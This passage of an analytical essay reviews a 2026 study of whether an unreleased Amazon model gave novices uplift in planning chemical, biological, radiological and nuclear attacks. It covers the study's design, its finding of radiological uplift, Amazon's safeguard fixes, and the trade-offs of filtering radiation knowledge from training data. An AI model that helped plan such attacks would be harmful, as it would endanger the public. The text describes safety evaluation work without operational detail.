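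In July 2026, Amazon and Nemesys Insights, which also assessed the earlier model, published a much larger study covering all four types of weapon. Gupta and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that Amazon had not yet released would help non-experts plan an attack more than the web alone. They invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants. (The group sizes they list add up to 531.)

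Participants planning a radiological attack had to have passed at least one college-level course on a subject related to radiation. They could be studying for a physics degree but could not have finished one. The researchers excluded people with no training because they could not act on a model's instructions, and experts because they would not need the instructions.

Each participant played a fictional attacker with an assigned target, type of material and fixed budget, and had six hours to write a plan. The researchers divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups. The search group had only the web, and the model group had the model. The crossover group planned with the web on the first day, then returned for four hours on a second day to revise their plans with the model.

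This allowed two comparisons. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans people wrote from scratch with the model and plans they wrote with the web. For radiological attacks, this compared 35 plans from the model group with 85 first-day plans from the other two groups. "Revisionist uplift" is the improvement in the crossover group's plans between the first day and the second. There were 43 such pairs of plans for radiological attacks.

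Sixty-seven specialists, some technical and others in terrorism or crime, scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. At least two of each kind read every plan, and the researchers brought in another when the specialists disagreed widely. The technical specialists rated how accurate and complete each step was and how likely it was to succeed. The terrorism and crime specialists rated how likely the authorities were to stop the attacker and how likely the non-scientific parts were to work.

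The researchers set a demanding test for "material uplift". In both the generative and the revisionist comparison, the model had to make a statistically significant difference on at least one measure, after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference also had to be at least 10 percent of the scale, which is one point on the eleven-point accuracy scale or ten percentage points on a chance of success.

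### What the study found

Gupta and colleagues report significant generative uplift on the technical measures for the radiological plans, the only plans that passed the threshold. They describe the radiological result as "slightly above" the threshold and the result across all four types of weapon as below it. The model therefore noticeably improved at least one part of the radiological plans, but the result does not suggest that it turned novices into experts.

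They also applied three supporting tests to the plans people had made with the model. In one, experts judged how often the model's instruction was as good as an expert teacher's. In another, they estimated each plan's chance of delivering the weapon (or, in the nuclear exercise, the fissile material) and compared the average with how often real plots had got that far.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
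|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, crossover and model groups | 47, 45, 45 | 45, 45, 49 | 42, 43, 35 | 44, 45, 46 |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Estimated chance of delivery | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Threshold from real cases | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |

Expert-level instruction was not enough to produce uplift. The model did about equally well on this measure for chemical and radiological attacks, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. (The remaining supporting test checked whether conversations included practical scientific instruction, and at least 96 percent did for every type of weapon.)

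Help may matter most when a task is neither trivial nor very hard, which could explain why a model would help most with a radiological weapon, which takes comparatively little skill. A novice's plan for a biological weapon may fail at so many points that better instructions hardly improve its chances, whereas a radiological plan may have only a few mistakes for a model to correct. The study was not designed to test this explanation.

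Amazon responded by adding training examples aimed at the areas where the model had helped and by updating its content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test, but they give no figures. Amazon, the only developer known to have confirmed radiological uplift, therefore dealt with it through output safeguards, without removing knowledge. However, such safeguards would do little to protect an open-weight model.

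### How far to trust the result

The generative comparison is more convincing than the revisionist one, in which the crossover group had both the model and four more hours to improve their plans on the second day. No group spent a second day revising with only the web, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time.

The model also affected radiological plans differently depending on whether people used it to write a plan from scratch or to revise one. Technical specialists gave the plans written from scratch a 28 percent chance of delivery and the revised plans 17 percent. Terrorism and crime specialists gave the plans written from scratch 21 percent and the revised plans 28 percent. Someone who starts with a weak plan may keep its scientific flaws and use the model mainly to improve the logistics.

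The comparison with real plots is weaker evidence than the table might suggest. Past radiological plots succeeded so rarely that the threshold is only 7 percent, which the biological plans would also roughly have met. The comparison also includes only model-assisted plans, so plans from the search group might have passed too. And real plots can fail because their members lose interest or the police arrest them for something else, but neither affects a plan on paper.

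Nobody carried out any of the plans, so every score is an expert's guess. The experts did not know who had used the model, and staff removed any mention of the model, but its fluent writing could still have made a plan look more complete than it was. The radiological experts estimated a 21 percent chance of mass casualties. The goal in that exercise was to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, not to kill them, so the estimate does not contradict the official view that few people would die from radiation.

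The study may also have missed some uplift. Requiring two significant results, with a strict correction, makes false alarms unlikely but real effects easier to miss in groups of about 45. The lack of confirmed uplift for chemical and biological weapons is therefore weaker evidence than the positive radiological result.

### Why the nuclear result says little about design

Participants in the nuclear exercise played a smuggler who had to obtain enough fissile material for one weapon and move it across an international border. They did not have to design or build the weapon. They needed no scientific education, because the researchers thought an introductory physics course would teach them little about weapons design and nothing about smuggling.

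A model with extensive knowledge of weapons physics might therefore have performed no better than a model with none. The null result is evidence only about help with acquisition and transport. It does not show that there is little weapons knowledge to remove, or that removing it would be useless.

Even that evidence is inconclusive. Gupta and colleagues based the 17 percent threshold on 23 known thefts or transfers of high-threat nuclear material, 19 of which ended with the authorities recovering it. The count excludes undetected thefts, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 37 percent. The plans' average of 8 percent falls within that range, so it may not be below the true rate.

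### What removal could change

A model could improve a radiological plan by supplying a fact the planner did not know. It could also put public facts in order, point out a missing step or a contradiction, or answer a follow-up question. Removing knowledge from the weights helps only with the first of these. The technical specialists scored accuracy and completeness separately, and a filter would probably affect accuracy more than completeness, since a model can check a plan for omissions with little knowledge of the subject.

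The search group had access to the public web but still did worse than the model group on some technical measures, which suggests that finding and organising information was part of the difficulty. If so, deleting facts might not help much, because a capable model could still look them up and organise them.

A filter might also delete the wrong documents. One that discards pages mentioning dirty bombs and radioactive contamination would remove the NRC's fact sheet, which includes advice to limit time near radioactive material, keep a distance and use shielding. It would probably also remove GAO's reports and a city's emergency plans. A physics textbook or a hospital equipment manual might never mention dirty bombs, so the filter would keep it, even though it might contain more of the science an attacker needs.

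A broader filter would catch those documents too, but it would also remove much more useful knowledge. Radiotherapy, medical imaging, industrial safety and emergency response all depend on knowing how radiation behaves, how it harms people and how to measure it. The same fact, sometimes in the same words, can help someone protect a crowd or endanger it. A developer might be able to separate nuclear weapon design from reactor physics, but radiological devices involve much less specialised weapons knowledge that could be separated out.

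### What doctors and emergency workers would lose

None of the filtering experiments described earlier tested whether a model could still help a radiotherapy department or an emergency planner. Rathi and Radford's models sometimes gave fluent but false answers about the medical subjects filtered from their training data, which would be particularly dangerous in a radiation emergency.

If, as the Sandia estimates suggest, evacuation would kill far more people than radiation, a wrong answer about whether to leave could do more harm than the radiation itself. The NRC advises that sheltering in place may be right in some cases and leaving quickly in others, depending partly on the material. A filtered model might give a frightened user the wrong advice or none at all. In an organised response, people should follow the authorities, but many would probably ask a chatbot as well.

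Accidents are also much more common than attacks. Of the 147 incidents that countries reported for 2024, 123 had no connection with trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA. Many such incidents involve radioactive sources that people throw away improperly or that turn up in scrap metal, where they can contaminate new goods. At Goiânia, people were in danger because they did not know what they had found. A model that recognised a warning label from a user's description, or told a scrap dealer whom to call, might prevent an injury.

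A developer could give an unfiltered model to hospitals and emergency services and a filtered one to everyone else, as Li and colleagues suggested for dangerous knowledge in general. That would work for a radiotherapy physicist, whose employer already has a licence, but not for a scrap dealer, a teacher or a family near an accident, who cannot apply for access in advance.

### An experiment that would settle it

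Researchers could test whether removal reduces radiological uplift by repeating Amazon's study with a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same model. One group would plan with web search alone, a second with search and the unfiltered model, and a third with search and the filtered model. Every group needs search because a real attacker would have it. Both models should answer without refusing, since refusals could hide the effect of filtering.

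The result could then be expressed as

share of uplift removed = (*U* − *F*) / (*U* − *S*)

where *U* is the average score with the unfiltered model, *F* the score with the filtered model and *S* the score with search alone. Suppose that search alone gives plans an average accuracy of 4 out of 10, the unfiltered model raises this to 5, and the filtered model to 4.8. The filter has then removed only a fifth of the uplift, and most of the model's help must have come from something other than the deleted facts. If the filtered model instead scored 4.1, the facts would account for nearly all of it.

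Such a study would need more people than Amazon's. For a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, when individual scores typically vary by *s* around their average, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

If scores have a standard deviation of two points, detecting a one-point difference takes about 64 people per group, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 256. The model group in Amazon's radiological study had 35 people. A study comparing filtered and unfiltered models with groups that small could miss a real difference, and testing several measures at once would require more people.

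Training a large model twice is expensive and might be the main cost, but a removable module like the one Roland and colleagues developed would provide both versions from one training run. The study could also include a group that revises its plans on a second day with only the web, to separate the model's help from the effect of extra time.

Radiotherapy physicists, safety officers and emergency planners could then test the same two models on legitimate work, writing the questions and scoring the answers without knowing which model produced them. If the filter removed half the uplift and did little damage to those answers, removal would be worth serious consideration even for a hosted model. Developers would have good reason to leave the knowledge in if the filter removed only a tenth of the uplift and made the emergency advice unreliable.

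### Securing the sources instead

Governments can also make the material harder to get, which hinders attackers whichever model they use. The formula gives a simple way to compare this with removal. Removal prevents harm of *m* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* per attempt. If better security instead stops a share *f* of the attackers who would have obtained material, it prevents *f* × *m* × *p*₁ × *H*. The two are equal when

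*f* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker with radioactive material has a 30 percent chance of success with an unfiltered model and 25 percent with a filtered one. Security would then do as much good as removal by stopping one in six of those attackers. This comparison favors removal because it assumes that the attacker cannot switch to another model or look up the missing facts.

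One way to improve security is to replace devices that contain radioactive material with machines that do not. The NNSA, which helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, runs the main US programme. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) reports that it removed 68 devices in 2025, bringing the total to 800. Much of this work replaces machines that use caesium-137 to treat blood before a transfusion, which X-ray machines can do equally well. By February 2026, the agency had removed, or had contracts to remove, 94 percent of the caesium machines in the United States, and Congress wants the rest gone by the end of 2027.

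The programme is voluntary and relies on incentives. In April 2026, South Carolina became the thirteenth US state or territory without any caesium irradiators, according to Nuclear News' *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026). The NNSA also removes unwanted sources from other countries. In May, it helped move part of a disused cancer-treatment machine from Guatemala to secure storage in the United States (NNSA, August 2026).

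Replacing radioactive sources also has limits. The National Academies committee found no broadly accepted substitute for many uses and no suitable substitute for some. Disposing of the old sources is expensive. In some poorer countries, replacing radioactive cancer treatments has harmed patient care because hospitals lacked the trained staff or infrastructure for the new machines. The committee recommended securing existing sources in such places until alternatives become practical.

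Radioactive sources that stay in use need guards, inventories and licensing checks. For the most hazardous ones, the NRC already requires background checks on people with access, systems to detect theft and plans for responding to it. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) found that the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. Several of these would extend tracking and licence checks to more sources. The commissioners could not agree on a proposed rule in March 2024, and the NRC had not changed its position two years later, according to GAO. A bill introduced in February 2025 to require the changes had made no progress in Congress a year later.

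Much of this dispute is about how to count harm. The NRC bases its security rules on certain deaths and injuries from radiation, while the NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security give more weight to economic damage. The National Academies committee wanted regulators to also consider later cancers and economic and social effects, because even a small release could have serious long-term consequences. The NRC also considers whether a new rule would interfere with medical treatment or the inspection of bridges and roads. A developer deciding whether to remove radiological knowledge has to weigh the same harms against the needs of much the same users. But the NRC can inspect a hospital's storeroom and correct a rule that goes too far, while a developer has to retrain the model to restore what a filter has deleted.
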